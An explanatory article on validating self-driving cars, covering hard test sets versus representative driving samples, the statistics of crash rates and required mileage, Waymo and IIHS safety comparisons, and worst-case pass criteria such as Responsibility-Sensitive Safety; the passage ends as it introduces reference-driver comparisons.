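# Hard test sets and representative data in the validation of self-driving cars

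## Two ways to test a self-driving car

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all of the driving under certain conditions. This includes steering and braking, recognising what is on the road, and deciding when to change lane or take a gap in traffic. If nobody in the car is ready to take over, the system's mistakes go uncorrected, so a company needs good evidence that the car drives safely before putting it on public roads.

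Regulators have begun to agree on the form of that evidence. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation centres on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track testing and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

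Engineers can test a self-driving car on a representative sample of driving situations or on a hard test set. A representative sample contains situations in the proportions in which the car will meet them, so most are uneventful. How often the system fails on the sample is an estimate of the failure rate that passengers and bystanders will live with. A hard test set contains situations chosen because they are dangerous or difficult, however rare they are. A score on it is not a failure rate, because a car that fails one case in ten may drive for months without meeting any of the cases in the set. But a hard test set can include deadly situations that are too rare to turn up in a representative sample.

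In each of three example dangers, another road user makes a surprising move and the automated car has to respond, but the difficulty differs. When a driver runs a red light and crosses the path of an automated car that has a green, the driver may be in plain view for several seconds, and the hard part is to predict in time that they won't stop. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, they are out of sight until very late, so much depends on how fast the car was going as it approached the van. When a cyclist swerves into the lane to avoid an obstacle such as an open car door, the door is the warning, and a system that tracks the bicycle perfectly but makes no use of the door will react late.

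Situations like these happen on real roads. Google reported three crashes of its test cars in Chandler, Arizona, in August 2016, and Fronteras Desk's *Three Chandler Google Test Cars Crashed In August* attributes one of them to a driver who ran a red light. A human was driving the test car at the time, so the crash is no evidence either way about the software. In its monthly report for May 2015, Google (2015) picked a night-time encounter with two cyclists as the interesting situation of the month.

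### Two meanings of validation

The word "validation" causes confusion in this field because the people who train the software and the people responsible for the vehicle's safety mean different things by it.

Much of a self-driving system consists of machine-learning models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train a model by giving it recorded examples while an automatic procedure changes the values until the model's outputs fit those examples. A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some data back. They use part of it, called the validation set, to compare versions of the model as they adjust its settings, and they keep the version that scores best. They leave another part, called the test set, unused until they have made that choice, then use it to estimate how good the chosen version is.

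The validation score is unsuitable for that estimate because developers use it to choose the best-scoring version, whose score may be partly luck. Suppose twenty versions would each handle 90 per cent of cases in the long run. On a validation set of 100 cases, their scores will vary by chance, and if this variation is independent between versions, the best score will typically be about 95. The developers will naturally pick the version with that score, which overstates how well it performs. The more versions they try, the larger the overstatement becomes. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the separate definitions in the European Union's AI Act: validation data are for evaluation and tuning, and testing data are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

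In safety engineering, validation means gathering evidence that a product is fit for its use. Engineers pair it with verification. According to *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), verification is usually summed up by the question "Are we building the system right?" and validation by "Are we building the right system?" Suppose one requirement is that the system must recognise a pedestrian in clear view at 50 metres. A team can verify that on thousands of images. But if nobody thought to require the car to slow down beside a parked van, the system may pass verification and still hit a person who steps out from behind the van. Validation should reveal the omission. It also has to cover more than the learned component, because safety requirements must hold once the AI system is part of the larger system (*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

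Both meanings of "validation" appear in connection with a single standard. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, has a part on "AI system safety validation". According to LHP, a consultancy, the data sets in the same specification include a validation set for comparing candidate models. A hard test set can serve either purpose. Engineers who run it every week to pick the better of two versions are using it as a validation set in the machine-learning sense. If they then show a regulator the winning score as evidence that the car is fit for the road, they are using the same cases for both purposes, and the calculation about the twenty versions applies.

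### Situations, and how often they occur

Designers build each self-driving system for a limited operating domain (in standards, the operational design domain), which is a set of places, speeds, weather conditions and times of day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also includes the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Test data can be called representative only in relation to a stated domain. A fair sample of suburban driving in Arizona, for example, would not be representative of driving in central London.

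A scenario is a described course of events on the road, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". Engineers can't run that description as a test until they turn it into a concrete scenario, which specifies details such as speeds and distances. For example, the car might be travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, walking into the lane at 1.5 metres a second. If the car doesn't brake, it reaches that spot in a little under a second and a half. At 40 metres the test is easy, and at 5 metres no system could stop in time. One description therefore covers many possible tests, and a pass on "the pedestrian case" means little unless we know which of them the engineers ran.

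People use "edge case" loosely for anything odd. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, define it more strictly as a rare situation that will still occur often enough across a whole fleet to be a problem, and that needs design work not yet done. They define a corner case as a combination of ordinary conditions that the designers expect individually, such as an iced road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. If the system handles the combination without special work, it is only a corner case. It is also an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination produces something new. An edge case may look unremarkable to a human, and they give the example of a light haze that makes the car's perception fail.

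By this definition the red-light runner is hardly an edge case, since every designer expects one. It belongs in a hard test set because it is dangerous. A hard test set will therefore contain some edge cases, along with dangerous cases that designers expect. Koopman and colleagues point out that an edge case stops being one once engineers have found it and dealt with it. Over the years a hard test set fills up with these former edge cases.

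These old cases are still useful because the software changes constantly, and a change that improves how the car handles cyclists may make it worse at junctions. A regression test is a case that engineers run again after each change to check that what worked before still works.

A hard test set does not show how often its situations occur on the road. This frequency, called exposure, is measured per mile or per junction crossing in the operating domain, and it is needed to convert a hard-test result into a risk on the road. Suppose a red-light runner crosses the car's path once in 50,000 junction crossings, and the system crashes in one of every twenty such encounters. It will then have one crash of this kind per million crossings. A hard test set can supply the one-in-twenty figure if the staged encounters resemble real ones, but the one-in-50,000 figure has to come from counting ordinary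 crossings. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024) describes a procedure that focuses simulation effort on varied and difficult scenarios. Its sampling step also returns the exposure to each type of scenario, so that the final score can weight them properly.

### Where a test can run

The cheapest way to test a self-driving car is replay. Engineers feed the sensor recordings of a past drive to a new version of the software to see what it would have recognised and decided. But the recording can't respond to the new version's decisions. If the old version drove on and the new one would brake, a cyclist in the recording still moves as if the car had driven on, so the comparison means little after a second or two.

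In closed-loop simulation, the system's own actions change what happens next. If the simulated car brakes, for example, the simulated cyclist has room. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, moved from replay to closed-loop simulation. 9to5Google's *Waymo details ‘Carcraft’ simulation software, ‘Castle’ testing site for self-driving car training* recounts that Waymo's simulator, Carcraft, was at first software for playing back drives. According to Nextgov's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Waymo's simulated cars covered 2.5 billion miles in 2016, while its real cars covered a little over 3 million on public roads. The simulated miles were not a representative sample, because Waymo focused on what its staff called "interesting" miles and left out the dull stretches of highway. Simulating more miles also doesn't fix a simulator's main weakness,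 which is that its pedestrians and sensors are only as realistic as the models behind them.

On a test track, the car, the brakes and the wet road are real, and the staff control what happens. Waymo (2020) compares its closed course to a tiny city where testers decide how many cyclists are on a roundabout and whether they follow the rules. Consumer Reports describes an early proving ground in the parking lot of an amphitheatre in Mountain View, California, where the drivers had to pack up their props whenever a visiting band's buses arrived. The later site, Castle, offered more than 20,000 structured tests. In one demonstration, four people played a sloppy moving crew unpacking boxes.

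Only testing on public roads exposes a car to situations nobody anticipated, in their real proportions. But it also puts the public at risk, and testers can't arrange for another driver to run a red light.

Engineers can run either kind of test with recorded drives or in a simulator. With recordings, for example, they can replay a random selection of ordinary drives as a representative sample, or only the near misses as a hard test set.

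### "Rare and diabolical" situations

Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), which the Google team posted that September, is an early public account of hard testing. The team's cars had driven more than a million miles by then, but the team conceded that it could not expect to see everything that might happen. The cars were adding 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week, so they would meet a situation that arises once in a million miles only once every 67 to 100 weeks on average. Each encounter would cover only one version of the situation, at one speed and one distance.

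So Google set up a special team "to dream up rare and diabolical situations" and stage them. Its members took things they had seen on test drives and on their own commutes, made them weirder and harder, and acted them out on a private track. The post's example is a person coming out of a portable toilet at the roadside, which is similar to the case of the pedestrian behind the van. The person came out slowly in some runs and sprang out in others, and the team varied the car's position, distance and speed. Engineers then recreated the scene in the simulator and changed details such as the pedestrian's height or angle into the traffic, producing hundreds or thousands of versions of one staged event. That autumn Google also had children help to test the cars' sensors and software. Korosec (2015), in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, connects this exercise with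 Halloween, when children wear unfamiliar costumes.

The post provides little evidence. It gives no pass rates and no figures for how often people burst out of roadside toilets, and a car passes a test if it merely does what the engineers expect. But it clearly describes a method, most of which is still in use.

Digital Trends reported that on the road, Google's cars also covered about 5,200 miles per disengagement (when the software gives up control or the test driver takes it back) in the last quarter of 2015, up from 750 a year earlier. The same week, Chris Urmson, the project's director, pointed to the track tests of "rare or wacky situations" and the thousands of simulated ones. Both kinds of evidence looked encouraging, so nobody had to choose between them.

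The two kinds of test can disagree about which version of the software is better. Suppose a new version avoids the red-light runner in 95 of 100 staged encounters, up from 85 for the old version. On a representative sample, however, the new version brakes hard for no reason twice as often, which raises the risk of being hit from behind. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method for selecting test cases and comparing the system with human drivers, which helps with parts of the problem. But *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that the field has no basis yet for judging what each approach to testing contributes to a safety assessment. When the two kinds of test disagree, it is an open question which should decide, and for what purpose.

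## What representative driving data can and cannot show

### What a fair sample measures

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the amount of driving that produced them. In the United States, companies have to report their automated cars' crashes to the federal government, but not their miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, studied the crash reports for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the operator Cruise had 50 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and its competitor Zoox had 10. Without the mileage, the researchers could not say whether 50 was a good or bad record.

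A hard test set has a similar gap, because it doesn't supply the exposure needed to calculate a crash rate. The strongest argument for a large representative sample is that it does, so engineers can calculate the rate without understanding the failures they count.

A representative sample can also contain failures that nobody imagined. A team that doesn't suspect that light haze can make the car's perception fail will not write a haze test. But if one drive in fifty takes place in haze, a random sample of 500 drives will include about ten hazy ones. Somebody still has to notice the failure. A crash is hard to miss, but if the car fails to see a pedestrian well out of its path, the team will learn of it only by comparing what the car detected with what was there.

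The sample also includes the ordinary driving in which needless braking shows up, which a team that looks only at staged emergencies would miss.

In public debate, one bad incident can attract more attention than years of uneventful driving. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that people should judge self-driving cars by consistent data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video.

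### How an average hides a rare danger

A system with a higher average success rate on representative data can still be more dangerous. Suppose that in 1,000,000 junction crossings, 10 involve a driver who runs a red light into the automated car's path. System A crashes in 8 of those 10 cases and makes no other mistake, so it succeeds in 99.9992 per cent of crossings. System B avoids a crash in all 10 cases but hesitates harmlessly at a green light on 10 other crossings. If a hesitation counts as a failure, B succeeds in 99.9990 per cent of crossings. Choosing by the average would therefore favour A, even though it crashes eight times and B never crashes.

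The obvious fix is to weight failures by severity. If one crash counts as much as 1,000 hesitations, A has 8,000 penalty points and B has 10. The exact weight hardly matters here, because B scores better whenever a crash counts for more than 1.25 hesitations.

But the weights only help if the sample contains a red-light runner. Suppose the team has 10,000 crossings instead of a million. The chance that any one crossing has no red-light runner is 0.99999, so the chance that all 10,000 have none is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90. In that case, System A will have a perfect record, because a weight of 1,000 applied to zero crashes is still zero. If B hesitated once, it will look like the worse system.

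A larger sample would help, but the team would need about 300,000 crossings to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one red-light runner, and A would still get through a single encounter one time in five. Engineers could stage a hundred such encounters in a simulator, which would make A's failures obvious. To estimate a crash rate from that result, they would still need data from ordinary driving on how often such encounters occur.

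### What a clean record proves

A car that has driven a long way without a crash may still have a true crash rate well above zero. A short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

Call the chance of a crash in any one mile *p*, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one mile is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The higher the crash rate, the luckier the car must have been to finish *n* miles without a crash. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which the clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

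e^(−*pn*) = 0.05

*pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a car drives *n* miles with no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on its event rate is about 3/*n*. A car with a higher rate would drive that far without an event less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the car is at least this safe.

System A's 10,000 clean crossings therefore show only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. Its true rate is 8 per million. The bound is correct but of little use to a team that wants to know whether A is as safe as a good driver.

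The same rule gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

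If there is one death during the test, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The calculation also assumes that the chance of a fatal crash stays the same throughout. If engineers change the software halfway, the earlier miles are evidence only about the old version, unless the team can show that the change made no difference to safety.

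### How many miles it takes to show an improvement

Even 275 million miles without a fatality would show only that the fleet's fatality rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate with reasonable precision, and how far to show that the rate is lower than the human one.

The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes counted. If the expected number is *x*, chance typically moves the count up or down by about √*x*. A 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or 1.96/√*x* as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20 per cent, *x* has to be 96. If the fleet's true death rate is the same as that of human drivers, the 100 cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 expected deaths, which would take about 400 years.

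To show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, a test has to rule out luck. If the fleet's true fatality rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, it would have a 50 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant improvement after 5 billion miles. For an 80 per cent chance, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. If the improvement were only 5 per cent, it would need 215 billion miles.

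Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's figures show:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013* | *1.09* | *77* | *190* |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the fleet has no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
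| Its own rate to within 20 per cent, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Deaths may well fall in proportion to injuries, but this is an assumption. A system that avoids thousands of low-speed collisions could have an excellent injury rate and still fail in a few high-speed situations that kill people.

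These mileages are a little optimistic in one respect, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. On the other hand, 20 per cent is a modest improvement, and a fleet much safer than human drivers would need fewer miles to show that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

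### What driverless fleets have since shown

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote their report. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That was about 50 million more than the 220.6 million listed three months earlier in the previous edition of Waymo's safety page. At that pace, the fleet would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

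To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records and mileage statistics from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police.

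By this estimate, human drivers would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67, which is 82 per cent fewer. They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. The counts include crashes that were entirely somebody else's fault.

The number of crashes in the smaller group is the main limit on comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. In an earlier count, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The margin of error on that comparison is almost the same whether the human figures cover 100 million miles or trillions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) is therefore mostly mistaken when it says that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is marginal beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

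The fleet has had too few of the most serious crashes to show much about which situations are still dangerous. The 95 per cent reduction corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from under one to almost nine. Even nine is far below 58, so the fleet's advantage over human drivers is clear.

The figures for single cities are weaker still. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles in 67.1 million miles, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.045 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.15, so the cars are very probably better. They had none in Atlanta either, but over only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is about 0.35, against a human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta data alone therefore can't rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers, although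 Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction for both cities.

IIHS checked the comparison independently. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag went off as reportable, but not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

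Only 22 per cent of the 736 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver. The driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. So the IIHS figure of 68 per cent fewer crashes refers to crashes that a person would typically report to the police. With 64 crashes, the 95 per cent margin on Waymo's rate is about a quarter either way, which puts the reduction between 61 and 76 per cent. The researchers' judgements about what people would report add some uncertainty that this margin doesn't include.

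The results vary widely between cities. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but its figure counts only injury crashes and covers a longer period. Across all the cities, IIHS and Waymo report similar reductions in injury crashes, of 81 and 82 per cent respectively.

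The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended the automated cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones. It is therefore unlikely that the automated cars braked needlessly often enough to cancel their other advantages. Still, rear-end crashes were the largest group of injury crashes in Waymo's own figures, with 88, and Waymo's reduction in them was only 48 per cent.

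Some critics, reported by Infobae, think the human benchmark is too easy. They argue that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Such braking probably explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo says that it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes, so the braking would prevent about an eighth of all crashes. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re and still under peer review, in which its fleet had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in the newest cars.

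The critics' point about distraction is harder to answer, because comparing the fleet with attentive, sober drivers requires knowing how many miles people drive in that state, and Waymo acknowledges that nobody has that data. A car that is much safer than the average driver can still hit somebody whom an attentive driver would have avoided.

### What crash rates leave out

All of this evidence comes from cars that were already carrying the public. Waymo calls it "retrospective validation" and says it uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. Fleet data can support a later approval, perhaps for another city, but a company can't use them to decide whether to release its first driverless car.

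Representative data are also slow to show whether a new software version is safe. Waymo's headline figures combine all its driverless miles across software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. Suppose the company replaced its software every month. Each version would drive about 17 million miles, and at its average rate the fleet would have a serious-injury crash about once every five months. A version three times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of getting through its month without one. The fleet has about 11 injury crashes of any severity a month at its present mileage, so counting those would give an earlier warning, but only if the new fault also caused minor injuries.

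The figures also do not transfer easily to a different operating domain, because they cover surface streets in five places with little or no snow. Waymo's method adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human benchmark also changes between editions. For injury crashes, it fell from 3.91 per million miles in Waymo's edition covering data through March 2026 to 3.77 in the next. Waymo reweights the benchmark by where its cars drive, so it can change even if human drivers crash as often as before.

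Fatal crash rates are the hardest to judge. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it includes deaths in the serious-injury category instead of reporting them separately. Its total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a fleet that has no deaths, runs unchanged software and drives on a national mix of roads.

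Waymo responds to the worry about rare dangers by saying that, at its present scale, its cars regularly meet pedestrians who appear from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. It argues that if its cars couldn't handle many such situations, their crash rate would not be so far below the human one. The inference is reasonable for dangers this common, but much weaker for a situation that arises once in 100 million miles. Even if the cars caused an injury every time they met that situation, this would add only 0.01 to a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the fleet would have met it only two or three times so far.

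Even for common dangers, a crash rate does not show how well the car responds. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. That 96 per cent reduction presumably comes partly from the cars not running red lights and partly from how they react when someone else does, but the crash types don't separate the two. Waymo's safety page doesn't give the number of red-light runners its cars have met. The crash rate per mile would be the same whether the 15 crashes came from 20 encounters or 20,000.

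Crash counts leave out some harms. If a driverless car stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance, a patient may die without a crash. If the car swerves and causes two other vehicles to collide but isn't touched itself, Waymo's comparison excludes the crash, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. According to Infobae, Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Phil Koopman argues that company dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

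## Defining the worst case and what counts as a pass

A crash rate is an average over everything a fleet does. Some machine-learning researchers hold that where one failure can kill, safety should be measured by a system's worst-case performance rather than its average. Engineers who take that advice have to define the worst case and decide how well a system must perform in it to pass, given that no system can avoid every crash.

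### Two arguments against the average

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance asks why self-driving cars have progressed so slowly while programs that generate text and images have improved quickly. Her main answer is that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure average performance, while a self-driving car has to match human drivers' worst-case performance. The best models correctly read about 99.9 per cent of the 10,000 handwriting images in one well-known benchmark, but the test can't measure much higher reliability because a handful of the images are ambiguous. For drivers, Vance starts from one death per 100 million miles and supposes that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal decision in 10 billion. The text-generation models of Redwood Research, a group working on worst-case performance, failed about once in 33,000 times, so by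 this estimate drivers are about 300,000 times more reliable.

But one death per 100 million miles is an average, taken over sober and drunk drivers on empty and crowded roads. Vance's figures really show that engineers need to know the average to far more decimal places than a benchmark can supply, which is the same problem that Kalra and Paddock expressed in miles. The comparison is also uneven, because the human figure counts only the decisions that ended in a death, and most bad driving decisions don't kill anyone. Many software mistakes are harmless too, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one camera image may detect them in the next, a fraction of a second later. Her argument is strongest where there is no time for a second look, as when somebody steps out from behind a van. Her remark that self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing is out of date, because Waymo now runs driverless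 cars in several cities.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument about systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage quickly. He argued that a guarantee of good average performance on the training distribution (the kinds of situations found in training, in the same proportions) is not enough for such systems. A system may later meet different kinds of situations, or fail with a small probability on familiar ones. Christiano wants assurance that even then it will never fail too badly.

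Self-driving cars have both gaps. A system trained in Phoenix may be sent to a city with snow, and System A in the earlier example had an excellent average but hit most of the red-light runners it met. But the damage from one car crash is limited, and people accept a low rate of crashes from human drivers, so the failure rate still matters. Christiano's worry applies more directly to a fault shared by every car in a fleet, because thousands of cars can repeat the same mistake until somebody stops them.

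Christiano's optimism about solving the problem applies less well to self-driving cars, because it mainly concerns what he calls malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something actively harmful. A car that overlooks a pedestrian in light haze fails through incompetence. Christiano also concedes that a team will probably miss some failures however hard it searches.

### Why the literal worst case is useless as a standard

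Let *L*(*x*) be the loss in scenario *x*, with zero for no harm and higher numbers for worse injuries. Taken literally, a system's worst-case performance is the largest loss in any scenario it could meet:

worst-case loss = max over *x* of *L*(*x*)

A car can pass this standard only by not driving, so a perfect system fails it just as a mediocre one does. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car reacts instantly and brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop and will hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h.

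Unavoidable crashes are hard to exclude from a test set because whether a crash is avoidable depends on when the test starts. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the test starts when the pedestrian appears, the crash is unavoidable. If it starts when the van comes into view, a driver could avoid the crash by slowing to 20 km/h, because at that speed the car could take half a second to respond and still stop within 5 metres.

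### Four workable criteria

Engineers have several ways to give dangerous cases more weight without demanding the impossible. Suppose they sort the situations a car meets into groups, where group *g* makes up a share *p* of all situations and the system fails in a share *r* of them. The ordinary average is then:

mean failure rate = Σ *p* × *r*, summed over the groups

In this invented example, the rare group contains the dangerous conflicts:

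| Group | Exposure | Failure rate | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 90% | 0.01% | 0.0090% |
| Awkward situations | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0099% |
| Dangerous conflicts | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0200% |
| All situations | 100% | | 0.0389% |

The system fails in one dangerous conflict out of five. Its mean failure rate still looks good, at 0.039 per cent (about one failure in 2,600 situations), because these conflicts make up only a thousandth of its driving. They account for just over half of its failures.

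Expected loss weights failures by severity, as the penalty points did for Systems A and B. If *s* is the average harm from a failure in a group, then:

expected loss = Σ *p* × *r* × *s*

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 point to a failure in ordinary driving, 10 to one in an awkward situation and 1,000 to one in a dangerous conflict. The expected loss is about 0.2 points per situation, and dangerous conflicts account for more than 99 per cent of it. Expected loss is the right quantity for estimating how much harm a fleet will do, but to calculate it we need to know how often each group of situations occurs, which is hardest to find out for the rarest groups.

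The worst-group failure rate needs no exposures:

worst-group failure rate = max over *g* of *r*

In the example it is 20 per cent. A realistic hard test set can supply this figure by itself, and a team can't improve it by doing better at easy driving. But the figure depends on how the team draws the groups. If they split the dangerous conflicts into ten smaller groups, one will probably have a failure rate well above 20 per cent, partly by chance. If they keep splitting until every case is its own group, the measure becomes the literal worst case again.

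Engineers can avoid drawing groups by ranking all cases by loss and averaging only the worst share α, perhaps 5 per cent. In finance this is known as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk:

expected shortfall = average of *L*(*x*) over the worst share α of cases

Suppose two systems each have an average injury risk of 2 per cent over 100 staged encounters. The first has a risk of 2 per cent in every encounter, and the second has a risk of 40 per cent in five encounters and none in the rest. Over the worst 5 per cent of encounters, the first system's average risk is 2 per cent and the second's is 40 per cent. This measure is less helpful on a representative sample, where nearly every case ends without harm. In the table above, the worst 1 per cent of situations contains all the failures along with many successes, so its failure rate is the overall rate multiplied by 100.

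Finally, a team can set a rule that the system must never break:

for every scenario *x* in the test set, the rule holds

One violation fails the system, however well it does elsewhere. This only makes sense for rules that a good system can always keep. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose such a rule for collisions when all the other road users behave reasonably. When somebody else behaves unreasonably, even a good system will sometimes crash, so they score the severity of the outcome instead and set a limit on how often each level of severity may occur:

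exposure × chance of an outcome at least that severe ≤ tolerable rate

Suppose a car meets a red-light runner once in 1,000 hours, and one such encounter in 200 causes a serious injury. That makes one serious injury of this kind in 200,000 hours, so the car fails if the regulator tolerates only one in a million hours. Drawing the groups differently also changes this result, but in the opposite direction from the worst-group rate. Splitting one scenario into ten makes each part rarer, and so easier to pass, unless the regulator tightens the limit to match.

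### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, is the best-known attempt to turn good driving into rules with a mathematical guarantee. If all road users follow the rules, they provably will not collide.

The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The rear car has a reaction time ρ, which *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* describes as the time after which a vehicle can apply a mitigating action. RSS assumes the most dangerous behaviour within stated limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*, while the rear car accelerates as hard as it can, at a rate *a*, throughout its reaction time. The rear car then brakes at a rate *b* that it can always reach.

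During the reaction time the rear car covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ. It then needs (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* to stop. The front car covers *u*²/2*B* before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

safe distance = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 23 metres. If the designers assume that their car can also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 9 metres. The proof is valid for both figures, so the protection it gives depends on whether the car can brake as hard as assumed with its tyres and the road conditions that day.

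The formula also takes the speeds and the gap as given. If the car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 50 km/h when it is really 30, the system will keep a distance of 23 metres where it needs 31. If the system doesn't detect the front car, it has no distance to calculate. RSS guarantees that correct information leads to a safe decision, but it doesn't measure how often the information is correct, so a team that relies on it still has to test perception separately.

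The guarantee against collisions also doesn't hold when somebody else breaks the rules, for example by running a red light. RSS then establishes who was responsible but doesn't protect the passengers. Myers and Saigol add that human drivers take precautions against other people's bad driving. They usually avoid stopping on a bend with poor visibility, for instance, even though the drivers behind have a duty not to hit them. RSS does not appear to cover this kind of caution.

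### An attentive driver as the yardstick

A 20 per cent failure rate in dangerous conflicts could be poor or excellent, depending on how many of the crashes a good driver would have avoided. To find out, engineers run the same tests on a reference driver, a model of an attentive, sober human driver.

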